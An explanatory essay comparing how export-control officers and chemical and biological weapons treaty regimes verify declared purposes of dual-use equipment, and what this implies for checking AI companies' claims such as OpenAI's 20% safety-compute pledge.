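# How inspectors check the declared purpose of dual-use equipment, and what carries over to AI computing

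## What it takes to confirm a declared purpose

AI companies sometimes announce that a certain share of their computing goes to safety research, and outsiders want to know whether that is true. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, over four years, on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Ten months later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the work of the team at the centre of the effort, and reported that the team had never received anything close to that share.

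Nobody outside OpenAI could confirm the declared purpose just by looking. Governments have had the same difficulty with other equipment for decades. A tank that grows bacteria for vaccines can also grow them for weapons, and a plant that makes pesticides may be able to make the ingredients of a nerve agent. In each case, the owner states the purpose. Three existing systems deal with such statements: checks by exporting governments on foreign buyers, international inspections of the chemical industry, and a treaty on biological weapons that has no inspectors. Their record gives some idea of what a check on AI computing could establish.

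### Terms

Equipment is *dual-use* when it can serve both permitted purposes and prohibited or feared ones. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of such equipment under its Export Administration Regulations (EAR). Its *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* defines the term more narrowly, as an item with civil applications as well as ones related to the military, terrorism or weapons of mass destruction. Only the broader definition fits AI computing, because no law forbids the other research that a company might do on the same chips. The worry is that the company does this research but labels it as safety work.

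A *declared purpose* is what the owner or buyer states that an item, a plant or a computing job is for. The *end user* is whoever finally receives and uses the item. BIS excludes forwarding agents and other intermediaries from its definition of end user. This makes sense because a shipment can pass through several parties, and the declared purpose concerns only the final recipient.

*Compute* is the work that AI chips do, and it can be measured in chip-hours (one chip running for one hour). Developers use it for *training*, in which they adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and for *inference*, in which they run the finished model, for instance to answer a customer. OpenAI does both on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources going into AI, puts OpenAI's users at around one billion in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. Research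 is harder to pick out. Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs of released models took only 9.6% of the $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. The other $4.5 billion or so went to work that did not directly produce a released model, presumably including most safety research.

*Safety research* is meant to make AI systems safer, and *capabilities research* is meant to make them more capable. Some work does both. For example, OpenAI's announcement lists training on human feedback as one of its techniques for aligning AI with what people intend, and the same technique helped turn language models into products people pay for.

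### Four claims, from location to purpose

"This equipment is for peaceful use" and "this compute is for safety research" both bundle together several claims, which differ a lot in how hard they are to check:

1. *Location*: the item is where its owner says it is.
2. *Capacity*: it can do as much as the owner says, and no more.
3. *Activity*: over some period, it did what the owner says it did.
4. *Purpose*: that activity served the end that the owner stated.

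A fermenter is a closed vessel in which microbes grow at a controlled temperature, with stirring and usually a supply of air. An inspector can confirm its location by finding it and reading the serial number. Confirming its capacity takes a little longer, because the inspector has to measure the volume and examine the seals and exhaust filters, which affect whether staff could grow a dangerous organism without infecting themselves. These facts change slowly, so the findings from one visit stay valid for a while.

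Activity is different because most of it happens when no inspector is there. The inspector has to work from traces, such as batch records, swabs from the valves, and invoices for the nutrient broth that microbes grow in. One useful technique is the *material balance*, which compares what came in with what the plant used, stored and sent out. If a plant bought broth for forty batches and its records show thirty, somebody has to account for the remaining broth. Traces also fade because staff clean the fermenter between batches, so a swab taken in June may pick up nothing from March.

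Even an inspector who knows exactly what grew in the vessel may not know its purpose. Some vaccines consist of a bacterial toxin that the manufacturer has made harmless, and to produce one the plant must first grow the bacterium and collect the active toxin. Up to that step, a vaccine maker and a weapons programme may be doing the same thing. Most of the evidence that distinguishes them is outside the vessel: whether the plant has equipment for inactivating the toxin, whether the quantity fits the number of doses ordered, and whether the staff publish. Quantity also matters legally under the general-purpose criterion, a treaty rule that bans all agents except in types and quantities that peaceful purposes justify. Revill (2023), in *Verifying the BWC*, expects any offensive biological programme to sit behind "a veneer of peaceful intent", and he regards most of the usual warning signs, such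 as secretive facilities or a lack of publications, as inconclusive on their own.

A rack of AI chips is a cabinet of linked servers, and one common design holds 72 chips. Inspectors can again confirm location by checking serial numbers, but a customer can rent the chips from another continent, so finding the rack tells inspectors little about who is using it. They can calculate capacity from the model and number of chips. Seventy-two chips running all year provide at most 630,720 chip-hours, and a company that promised a fifth of them to safety research would have to devote 126,144 chip-hours to it.

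Activity is in some ways harder to check on the rack than on the fermenter. The rack leaves no broth to weigh, and once a job has ended and the operator has cleared the memory, the chips hold little evidence of it. Logs, power readings and the resulting model may survive, but the owner controls most of these. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) split the task in two. Inspectors must confirm that the declared uses of compute were what the owner reported, and that there were no undeclared uses. A claim about the share of compute used for safety work requires both checks. If the company above truthfully reports its 126,144 chip-hours of safety work but leaves out a second, identical rack on which it does none, its report would pass the first check even though the real share is 10%.

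Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually check both halves with a mix of chip security features, monitoring devices, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. Their working paper had not been peer reviewed, and they concede that nobody has yet built or stress-tested many of the technologies. Their proposal also stops short of confirming purpose. They write that inspectors might establish that a company trained a model with fewer than some number of operations, but that it would take a separate analysis to show that this limit addresses the underlying concern.

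OpenAI's own research plan illustrates that last gap. The plan included deliberately training misaligned models to test whether the company's detection methods would catch them. Even with perfect records of such a job, an inspector would see a company making a badly behaved AI system, much as the inspector at the vaccine plant sees people collecting toxin. The plan's larger goal was a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", and a system that can do alignment research at that level can probably do other kinds of AI research too. A hostile purpose at a fermenter eventually requires further physical steps that an inspector can look for, such as drying the product or loading it into a weapon, but in AI research the same file may be both the safety result and the capabilities result.

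### What OpenAI declared

Some of the trouble with the 20% pledge starts with its wording. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would calculate the figure. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 103,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common yardstick) at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. Suppose the 2023 figure is close to what OpenAI had "secured to date", though contracts for future chips could push the true base well above it. If the promise meant 20% of that base in every year, it required about 20,600 chips running continuously. If it meant 5% a year, it required about 5,150. Those are 1.2% and 0.3% of the 2025 fleet, so by this rough calculation OpenAI could have kept its promise and still have been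 spending only around a hundredth of its compute on the problem two years later.

The evidence that it fell short is fairly good, though it has limits. Kahn's sources agreed on the shortfall and said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and that higher-ups routinely refused the team's requests for extra chips in between. They spoke anonymously, some for fear of losing their jobs or their shares, and OpenAI did not comment. According to Tech Brew, *The New Yorker* reported in 2026 that the team got around 1 to 2%, on the oldest hardware. If that percentage refers to the same base, it rules out an even 20% or 5% a year for the team, but not the back-loaded reading, whose fourth year runs until July 2027.

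OpenAI could also answer that the team was the wrong thing to measure, because the pledge went to "the problem of superintelligence alignment" and the announcement expected many teams to contribute. The announcement did separate that problem from the company's existing work on the safety of current models, which it described as additional. In August 2024, after the company had disbanded the team, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman restated the commitment as at least 20% for "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post that Engadget's *OpenAI vows to provide the US government early access* (2024) reproduces. This target is much easier to meet because it appears to include the work that the 2023 announcement had kept separate, but Altman presented it as what the company had said all along.

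So a checkable version of the claim would have to specify in advance the total, the period and the kinds of work that count. The quarterly budgets suggest that OpenAI had records an auditor could have used. People without access to such records have tried other methods. *How much of AI labs' research is safety*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used the companies' public research output, and a commenter objected that they publish little of their relevant work on frontier language models.

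### Three regimes

Export controls are the oldest of the three. The United States has licensed exports of sensitive goods since the 1940s, and now does so under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The exporter applies to BIS for a licence and states who the end user is and what the item is for. BIS, or officials acting for it, then make *end-use checks* on some of these transactions, either before the licence decision or after delivery. BIS posts export control officers abroad for this work, including in Beijing, Dubai and Istanbul. A check after delivery is a *post-shipment verification*. According to an older BIS account, it is meant to confirm that the item reached the authorised user and that the user is doing with it what the application claimed. In the terms above, it covers location, activity and some part of purpose. The International Trade Administration, another Commerce Department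 agency, instead describes end-use checks as a way to find out whether a party is "a reliable recipient". This judgement about the buyer's character can stand in for facts about use that a short visit won't reveal.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which entered into force in 1997, governments make the declarations. Each member state collects figures from its chemical industry and reports them every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The reports cover plants that handle more than certain amounts of *scheduled chemicals*, which are those on the treaty's three lists, and many other plants that make organic chemicals. The OPCW sends its own inspectors. Revill gives the OPCW's 2023 budget as $81.2 million, including $32.4 million for verification and inspections, which covered 162 inspections of chemical facilities.

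The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, defines what it bans by purpose. Since the late 1980s, its members have been supposed to file yearly reports on matters including high-containment laboratories and biodefence programmes. The reports go to a UN support unit, which Revill puts at four people, and no international body visits sites to check them.

OpenAI's declaration had no equivalent to these arrangements. The company made it to the public in a blog post, and no one had the job of checking it.

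### Deterrence, and what a clean check is worth

A regime can be poor at catching false declarations and still discourage them. If a false declaration brings the declarer a gain *G*, discovery brings a loss *L*, and the chance of discovery is *p*, then lying is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *p* × *L*. Inspectors who visit one plant in ten each year, and who see through half the false declarations at the plants they visit, have a *p* of 5% a year. This adds up to about 40% over ten years if the chances are independent, and even within a single year it is enough to deter anyone who stands to lose more than twenty times what they would gain. One of Revill's criteria for a workable regime is that the risk of detection should increase what a violator stands to lose.

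The formula also shows why *L* needs as much attention as *p*. The US Commerce Department's inspector general reviewed end-use checks meant to keep restricted goods out of Russia and Belarus (Commerce OIG, 2026). It found weaknesses in how BIS picked high-risk shipments, which lowers *p*, and in how BIS completed enforcement actions against potential violators, which lowers *L*. For an AI company that overstates its safety research, *L* has so far been mostly bad press.

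Deterrence is of limited help in judging whether a particular declaration is true. A clean result is stronger evidence when the check was more likely to expose a lie. Suppose an outsider initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a declaration is false, and the check never raises a false alarm. If the check would catch 90% of lies, a clean result lowers that chance to about 2%. If it would catch 50%, the chance falls to 11%. If it would catch 10%, the chance falls only to 18%, so the outsider has learned almost nothing.

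A single visit can be a strong check on where equipment is and a weak check on what it is used for. An inspector who walks through a data centre and counts racks would probably notice if a hundred were missing, but would almost certainly not notice a capabilities project running under a safety heading. "No violation found" is then a fair report on location but says almost nothing about purpose. To report "purpose confirmed", the inspector needs positive evidence that the declared purpose explains what happened and that the alternatives don't fit. The US Government Accountability Office drew a similar distinction in the subtitle of *Export Controls* (2004), where it described post-shipment checks as providing "limited assurance" of proper use. For biological weapons, Revill writes of an "increased level of assurance" and expects the evidence in many cases to fall well short of proof beyond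 reasonable doubt, which leaves governments to make a political judgement.

Baker and colleagues point out a partial way around this. A regime can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or make it a breach in its own right. Inspectors then have something definite to report even when they can't see what went on inside the vessel or the cluster. This requires a rule that obliges the owner to answer, and OpenAI was under no such rule when it left Kahn's questions unanswered.

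## Writing purpose into a treaty rule

Inspectors can press an owner about purpose only if a rule makes purpose relevant, and such rules are hard to write. Banning every substance that could poison people would stop the production of pesticides and many medicines, while banning only substances "made for war" would let a violator deny the intent. Older law mostly avoided this problem. According to *Biological Weapons Convention*, a page by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited only the use of biological weapons, which is easy to distinguish from making a vaccine. The BWC and the CWC also ban production and possession, so their drafters needed the general-purpose criterion, which exempts only what peaceful work justifies.

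### The wording of the two articles

Article I of the BWC, as reprinted by the National Academies Press, bans members from ever developing, producing, stockpiling or otherwise acquiring or retaining biological agents and toxins whose types and quantities "have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". Prophylactic work prevents disease, for instance by vaccination. A second paragraph extends the ban to weapons, equipment and delivery systems whose design is meant for spreading these agents in war or with other hostile aims.

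The first paragraph doesn't mention intent, so a government with a large stock of anthrax bacteria can't satisfy it by promising to behave well. The government needs a peaceful activity that justifies having that organism in that amount.

The second paragraph relies on design, which is a weaker test for dual-use equipment. One member reserved the right to decide for itself which items the paragraph covered, and the United States objected. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the ICRC (the Red Cross body concerned with the law of war), reports the US view that an item's design had to show either that it could have no use other than the banned one or that someone intended it to be capable of that use. The ICRC remarks that few weapons or means of delivery would meet these criteria. An ordinary crop sprayer, for example, presumably would not.

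Article II of the CWC defines toxic chemicals and their precursors as chemical weapons unless their owner intends them for a purpose that the treaty does not prohibit and their types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals through its action on life processes, and a precursor is any reactant that takes part at any stage in making one. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release toxic chemicals are also chemical weapons.

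The treaty permits four groups of purposes:

- industrial, agricultural, research, medical, pharmaceutical and other peaceful purposes
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military purposes that don't depend on toxicity as a method of warfare (a poisonous rocket fuel would qualify)
- law enforcement, including domestic riot control.

An exempt chemical has to meet both conditions, so failing either one is enough to lose the exemption. Someone who keeps a few grams of a common laboratory chemical to poison a neighbour fails on intent, even though the quantity is ordinary. If a factory stores fifty times what its products could ever use, it fails on quantity, whatever its managers say they intend. The definition also covers chemicals that are on none of the treaty's lists, such as chlorine, which waterworks buy in bulk. *What is a chemical weapon?*, a post on the disarmament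 blog The Trench, explains that chlorine becomes a chemical weapon when someone releases it as a method of warfare or to harm people.

"Types and quantities" is the part of the rule that an inspector can check, because it depends on what the work requires rather than on what someone intends. For a manufacturer, the justified quantity is roughly the number of units produced multiplied by the amount of material in each, plus waste and a sensible reserve. This calculation only works when someone knows how much the work requires. It is of little use for living agents, which can be regrown from a tiny sample, and there is no formula for how many chip-hours an AI safety result should take.

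One of the treaty's definitions includes a numerical limit on permitted use. Equipment counts as a chemical weapons production facility if it has been used since 1946 to make an unlisted chemical that could serve as a weapon and whose permitted uses in the country require no more than one tonne a year. The definition excludes facilities with a capacity below one tonne, as well as plants where the chemical is an unavoidable by-product, makes up no more than 3% of total output, and is made at a site subject to declaration and inspection.

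### Three lists and a fourth category

The CWC defines toxic chemicals too broadly for anyone to monitor them all, so its three schedules narrow what governments must declare and where inspectors can go. The schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to their preamble in the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

Schedule 1 covers agents such as sarin and mustard, along with a few of their last-stage precursors. They have very few peaceful uses, so the type of chemical is almost enough to raise suspicion. A member may acquire them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, and may hold no more than one tonne in total. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026) records that the British government licensed 11 organisations to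 produce, possess or use such chemicals that year, two of which could produce them. Schedule 2 contains other toxic chemicals and precursors with some commercial use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry often makes in bulk. Phosgene, for instance, was a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make polyurethane.

The fourth category, *other chemical production facilities*, covers plants that make unscheduled *discrete organic chemicals*, a class that includes nearly all carbon compounds. The category is not defined by a list of dangerous substances. The UK government (2016) says in its guidance on inspections that these plants are included because of their "versatile production capabilities". For example, a plant that makes an insecticide might be able to switch to a different chemical the following year.

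The annual thresholds below come from the treaty's verification annex (available from the Federation of American Scientists as *Annex on Implementation and Verification*), British guidance, and India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention.

| Category | Example | Declare above | Inspectable above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, mustard | Separate rules; national ceiling of 1 tonne | Every declared facility |
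| Schedule 2, part A, starred | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | Amiton, a nerve agent | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B (precursors) | Thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities, chemicals with phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine | Many pesticides | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Other facilities, all unscheduled organic chemicals | Many solvents | 200 tonnes | 200 tonnes |

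The Schedule 2 amounts cover production, processing and consumption, so a factory that only uses a chemical also has to declare it. For the categories below Schedule 2, only production counts.

The thresholds range from one kilogram to 200 tonnes, based on a rough judgement of how much of each chemical peaceful users need. Hardly anyone needs a kilogram of BZ, whereas 30 tonnes of phosgene is a modest amount for a plastics manufacturer. The thresholds also limit how much has to be declared and inspected. In 2025, according to the same British report, nine organisations declared Schedule 2 activities, none declared Schedule 3 production and 66 declared unscheduled organic chemicals. At least in Britain, then, most of the declared industry makes no scheduled chemicals.

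### What an ink maker declares

Thiodiglycol is a liquid used in inks, dyes, cosmetics, plastics, lubricants and arthritis drugs. Textile firms also use it to soften fabric and carry dye. The OPCW's *Most Traded Scheduled Chemicals 2022* (2022), a brochure that helps governments recognise such chemicals in trade, lists these uses. Thiodiglycol is also a direct precursor of mustard, a chemical weapon that burns skin and lungs. The OPCW's *Guide to Schedules* (2018) uses the pair to illustrate how the schedules relate, with mustard on Schedule 1 and thiodiglycol on Schedule 2.

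Suppose a British company makes 200 tonnes of ink a year, and the ink is 10% thiodiglycol. (These figures, and those that follow, are invented.) The company needs 20 tonnes of the chemical a year, so it must file a declaration, and OPCW inspectors can visit.

The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Chemical Weapons Convention guidance notes* (2025) list what a company reports on the form. It identifies the site, the plant and the owner, and says whether the plant handles Schedule 2 chemicals whenever it operates or only for part of the year. It gives the year's totals for thiodiglycol bought, imported, processed, consumed, sold, exported and thrown away, and names any British suppliers. It states the purpose by choosing from a list of product groups, and an ink maker would probably choose code 533, "Pigments, paints, varnishes and related materials". Knowingly giving false information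 is a criminal offence. The treaty also requires a forecast for the coming year.

A three-digit code describes a purpose only roughly, and an inspector learns more from the reported amounts. In the treaty, *processing* means physical handling such as blending, while *consumption* means turning a chemical into a different one. An ink maker who blends thiodiglycol into ink reports 20 tonnes processed. If the form also showed 15 tonnes consumed, the company would have to explain what it had turned them into. Burning waste counts as consumption, so the explanation could be innocent, but 15 tonnes would be a lot of waste.

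In an ordinary year the company might start with 3 tonnes in store, buy 21, blend 20 into ink, discard half a tonne and finish with 3.5. The figures balance, and the closing stock would last about two months. Suppose it instead buys 60 tonnes and sells the same amount of ink. After blending and waste, 42.5 tonnes should remain. If they are missing, the material balance fails and inspectors have an obvious problem to pursue. If they are in the warehouse, the material balance closes, but the quantity still looks unjustified because the company is holding two years' supply of a mustard precursor. The treaty rule covers this second case, which inspectors would miss if they only checked that the figures balanced.

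Even so, 42.5 tonnes isn't proof of cheating. The company may have bought cheaply in bulk or expected a large order, and inspectors could check that explanation against its forecast and its customers' letters. No fixed amount of thiodiglycol is suspicious either, since a firm that makes 600 tonnes of the same ink needs all 60 tonnes. A cheat could therefore overstate how much ink it makes. The form is not much help against this, because ink with 10% thiodiglycol falls below the 30% concentration at which the British rules require the seller to name its customers. Inspectors would have to look for evidence of the ink, such as sales records and deliveries of the other ingredients.

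The thresholds also leave gaps. Three sites that each use 9 tonnes must all file declarations, but none reaches the 10 tonnes that would open it to routine inspection. A firm that buys thiodiglycol diluted to 25%, and never concentrates it, could handle 100 tonnes of the mixture without declaring the site, though the mixture contains 25 tonnes of the chemical. The treaty allows exemptions for weak mixtures because recovering the chemical takes effort, unless the ease of recovery and the total weight pose a risk. Without such exemptions, businesses that only buy ink containing the chemical would have to file declarations.

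### Lists that age, and a rule that doesn't

The ink example works because thiodiglycol is on a list. The plant manager can look up its registry number and weigh the drums, and two inspectors who do the same should agree. Thiodiglycol also has its own international customs code. Governments must report their national imports and exports of each Schedule 2 chemical by partner country, so if one member reports sending 40 tonnes to another that reports receiving 25, the 15-tonne gap can be investigated. A rule about purpose alone gives governments no such figures to compare.

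But a list covers only what its drafters knew about and could agree on. The CWC's schedules took effect in April 1997, and members did not change them until June 2020. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) describes claims published in that period that Soviet scientists had investigated a new class of nerve agents, the *novichoks*, more toxic than those on Schedule 1. The treaty's *Annex on Chemicals* would have allowed members to add them earlier, since a chemical can qualify if it was developed as a weapon or closely resembles a chemical already listed. Kelle, who worked at the OPCW from 2013 to 2019, writes that the issue reached its agenda only after the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal and his daughter were poisoned with a novichok in Salisbury, England, in March 2018. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. A second poisoning with the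 same chemical that June killed one person.

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of novichoks to Schedule 1 in October 2018, and Russia made a wider proposal the following month, according to the Arms Control Association's *Updating the CWC*. Members adopted changes from both proposals on 27 November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, 27 months after the Salisbury attack and 23 years after the treaty came into force. This was a success by the OPCW's standards at the time, and Kelle calls it "a temporary island of cooperation" amid disputes over Syria's compliance.

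The members tried to make the additions last. Three of the four new entries describe whole families of compounds. By a rough count, the first covers more than 6,000, counting only those with unbranched carbon chains. Chemists have probably never made most of these. A family entry therefore covers some of the variations that a weapons programme might try, but not a new kind of molecule. The changes added no precursors to Schedule 1, so any ingredients of the new agents that were not already listed remained unlisted.

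Even before 2020, anyone who made the novichok used in Salisbury to poison people had made a chemical weapon under Article II, whether or not the agent was listed. The amendment made the new entries subject to the treaty's declaration and verification rules, as Costanzi Research explains. Until then, the Salisbury agent was an unscheduled organic chemical containing phosphorus and fluorine, and the industry rules required a declaration only above 30 tonnes a year. The fourth category was supposed to make up for the limits of the lists, but its threshold was too high to catch an amount meant for killing a few people.

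A violator can also use a published list to see what to avoid. Before 2020, anyone reading Schedule 1 could see that this agent was absent and would attract less scrutiny. Adding it reduced that problem but created a smaller one, because the entry had to describe the chemical structures, and every reader could then see that governments took them seriously as weapons. I expect any list of sensitive items to involve this trade-off.

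The general-purpose criterion has no such gaps, and it covered the novichoks from the treaty's first day. Its weakness is that somebody has to apply it to chemicals that have no declaration form. Pearson (2006), in *The Importance of Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention*, quotes a description of the criterion as "absolutely vital to the future of the treaty". He also notes that Britain concluded in its annual report for 1999 that national authorities needed to consider further how to apply the criterion. In 2022, Kelle was still recommending that members reaffirm and clarify it.

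Ricin, a poison from castor beans, falls under both treaties, but their limits on it differ. The CWC lists it on Schedule 1, so it counts towards a country's one-tonne ceiling, and a British laboratory generally needs a licence to hold it. The BWC lets a member keep as much as peaceful purposes justify, and Article I gives no figure for how much that is. In 1992, seventeen years after the BWC took effect, the Netherlands gave a group of government experts a paper, cited by Revill, titled "A search for discriminators between permitted and prohibited activities in technical microbiology".

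## End-use checks on exported goods

A treaty rule applies to everything that a country makes or holds. An end-use check is much narrower, because it concerns one shipment and the companies that bought or received it. BIS completed 1,840 such checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to BIS's *Annual Report to Congress*. (US fiscal years begin the previous October, so fiscal 2025 started in October 2024.)

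In an invented example, a Malaysian company orders a five-axis milling machine from an American manufacturer and says the machine will cut blades for power-station turbines. This kind of machine shapes complicated metal parts very precisely, so it could also make missile components.

### Before the machine ships

The manufacturer applies to BIS for a licence and passes on what the buyer says the machine is for. Under an older version of the rules, reproduced on omb.report, it could do this with a "Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser", signed by the company receiving the item and the company paying for it. The exporter had to file its first application within six months of the signature and could reuse the statement for two years after that. The statement could therefore be up to two and a half years old when it supported a new application.

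BIS can then order a *pre-license check*. According to Diaz Trade Law's *BIS End-Use Checks*, which summarises BIS's guidance, this check establishes whether the parties are genuine, assesses the risk of diversion and validates the information in the application. The machine has not been exported yet, so the officer can only judge whether the buyer is plausible. In the example, the officer would check whether the factory exists, makes turbine blades and has enough orders to need another machine.

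Few licence applications lead to a check before shipment. Only 54 of the 1,840 checks in fiscal 2025 took place before shipment, while BIS processed about 30,500 applications in calendar 2025. That is roughly one pre-shipment check for every 565 applications, although the two periods don't quite match.

In a 2025 review of firearms exports, GAO reported that officers need to make a pre-license check within 14 days of the request, which agents travelling from the United States can rarely manage. Where BIS has no officer nearby, it asks diplomats or International Trade Administration staff to do the check as a "favor". They made about 7% of the firearms checks in fiscal 2021–2023, mostly before shipment. They generally have no investigative training, and the trade staff also have a conflict of interest, because the same person might introduce an American gun maker to a foreign distributor and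 later have to check that distributor, with the sale depending on the result.

### Choosing which shipments to visit

The other 97% of checks are post-shipment verifications. BIS can make them on goods that never needed a licence, as Diaz Trade Law points out. In those cases the officer may have little more than the shipping papers to compare with what the buyer says.

BIS's export compliance specialists choose which shipments to check by searching shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. They then ask the exporter for documents the officer can take to the check, such as the licence and its conditions, the invoice, and a description or photograph of the item.

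In practice, the specialists selected checks in quite different ways. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) covered checks related to Russia and Belarus in fiscal 2022 and 2023. The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected those checks. The specialists searched millions of records largely by hand, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack". One looked for shipments 12 months old, while another went back as far as five years. Most gave no indication that they used BIS's targeting guidelines, and one was unfamiliar with them. None had carried out a risk assessment for their region.

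BIS had received a warning about this. After a 2020 audit, it agreed to write standard procedures, but its guides explained only how to enter data into its case system.

### What an officer can see

The buyer knows the officer is coming. Diaz Trade Law says the US embassy or consulate, or in some countries the host government, contacts the company and identifies the transactions in question. The Malaysian company would therefore have time to clear away any work it didn't want the officer to see.

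BIS's export control officers made about 88% of the checks in fiscal 2025. GAO counted 11 of these positions in October 2024, so each officer would have made around 147 checks a year, or about three a week. The officers also organise events for foreign companies and coordinate export controls with host governments. None of the four officers GAO interviewed had overlapped with their predecessor in the region.

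At the factory, the officer can find the milling machine and compare its serial number with the invoice. This is strong evidence of its *location*, at least on that day. The officer can also establish most of its *capacity* by checking the model number and any modifications.

The evidence for *activity* is weaker. The officer can look at the part on the machine, but that shows only what it is making during the visit. The officer can also read job sheets and ask the operators what they made last month, but the company supplies the sheets and employs the operators. US officials have sometimes demanded more for exported supercomputers, including records of the jobs run on them.

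The officer judges *purpose* mainly by what kind of company owns the machine. A firm with turbine customers, a stock of finished blades and no military ties has a believable reason to own it. The officer can often spot a two-person trading company with an empty workshop, which has no such reason, but a real turbine manufacturer that also makes missile parts would be much harder to catch.

A buyer can also pass the visit honestly and sell the item later. GAO describes a case in which an American exporter legally sent a firearm to Peru under a Commerce licence, and an assassin used it in 2023 to kill an Ecuadorian presidential candidate. Even an accurate check on the first buyer would not have detected the gun's later movement across the border.

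### Three ratings

After the visit the officer writes a trip report and recommends a rating. A specialist records the result, and a supervisor makes the final decision. The ratings have different consequences:

- *Favorable* means that the end user is using the item in full compliance with the licence and the regulations. BIS takes no further action.
- *Unfavorable* means that the officer found signs of a violation, such as unauthorised use or diversion to someone else. The specialist must put the parties on an internal watch list and open an investigative lead.
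- *Unverified* means that the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because nobody was at the address or the company refused access. The specialist must put the parties on the watch list and may nominate them for the public Unverified List.

A favorable rating is best read as a finding that the item was there, the company was real and nothing contradicted its account. "Full compliance" is a strong conclusion to draw from one visit that the buyer expected.

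The separate *unverified* rating stops BIS from counting a failed visit as a clean one. BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that a check can also fail because the recipient cannot produce the goods or documents showing what happened to them. BIS may then lack the evidence to accuse anyone, but it can still make trade with the company harder.

Companies on the watch list face closer screening when they appear on later licence applications. Companies on the Unverified List cannot receive goods under licence exceptions, which let exporters ship some controlled goods without an individual licence. They must also sign a statement before receiving goods that need no licence.

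The harsher Entity List names parties that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them the items specified in each party's entry. BIS also lists addresses associated with shipping sensitive goods onward to countries of concern. A committee drawn from several departments can add a company by majority vote, but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

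Investigations take much longer than listings. In the period the May audit covered, BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus and closed only seven of them. The auditors noted that a case generally takes four to five years.

### The 2026 audits

In June 2026, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General published a second audit, on China and Hong Kong. *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* examined every post-shipment verification that BIS approved for exports there between October 2019 and September 2024. The auditors compared BIS's case records with its own deadlines and interviewed staff about checks that had stayed open. They didn't repeat any visits, so they assessed how BIS managed the checks but not whether the officers reached the right conclusions.

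| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Verifications approved | Exports per verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 18,600 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 24,600 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 32,600 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 8,000 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 10,300 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 14,600 |

Of the 642 verifications, 99 remained open in the case system. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which involved goods worth about $1.75 million. The auditors redacted the descriptions of those goods from the public version at BIS's request.

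The other 76 had missed BIS's deadlines for closing a check. Specialists are supposed to send a favorable result to their supervisor within ten days and any other result within five, but half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, specialists had not put Chinese parties with unsatisfactory results on the watch list in 13 cases, and had not opened an investigative lead in five. A company could have failed a check and then applied for more American goods without triggering the extra screening.

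BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The case system couldn't alert anyone to overdue checks, so supervisors had to open each record to find them.

The May audit found similar gaps in the follow-up. BIS recorded 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus: 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Specialists had opened no investigative lead for seven of the 38 unfavorable checks. They had left 15 entities from the unverified checks off the watch list and added another 19 only after the auditors asked. One addition came 706 days after BIS closed the check.

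BIS also put few of the unverified companies on the public list. It added none from the 29 unverified checks in fiscal 2022 and eight from the 65 in fiscal 2023. One company had not answered BIS's request and had no premises in Hong Kong, where it was supposed to receive the goods. The officer recommended listing it, but nobody nominated it, which supervisors blamed on staff turnover.

The auditors also reviewed the evidence behind the ratings for 157 of the 676 checks, including all those rated unfavorable or unverified and 25 rated favorable. In 111 of the 157, the case system lacked supporting records such as shipping papers or evidence from the site. Specialists later produced documents for 79 of these but couldn't find even the trip report for seven. Supervisors had therefore often decided ratings from a summary alone.

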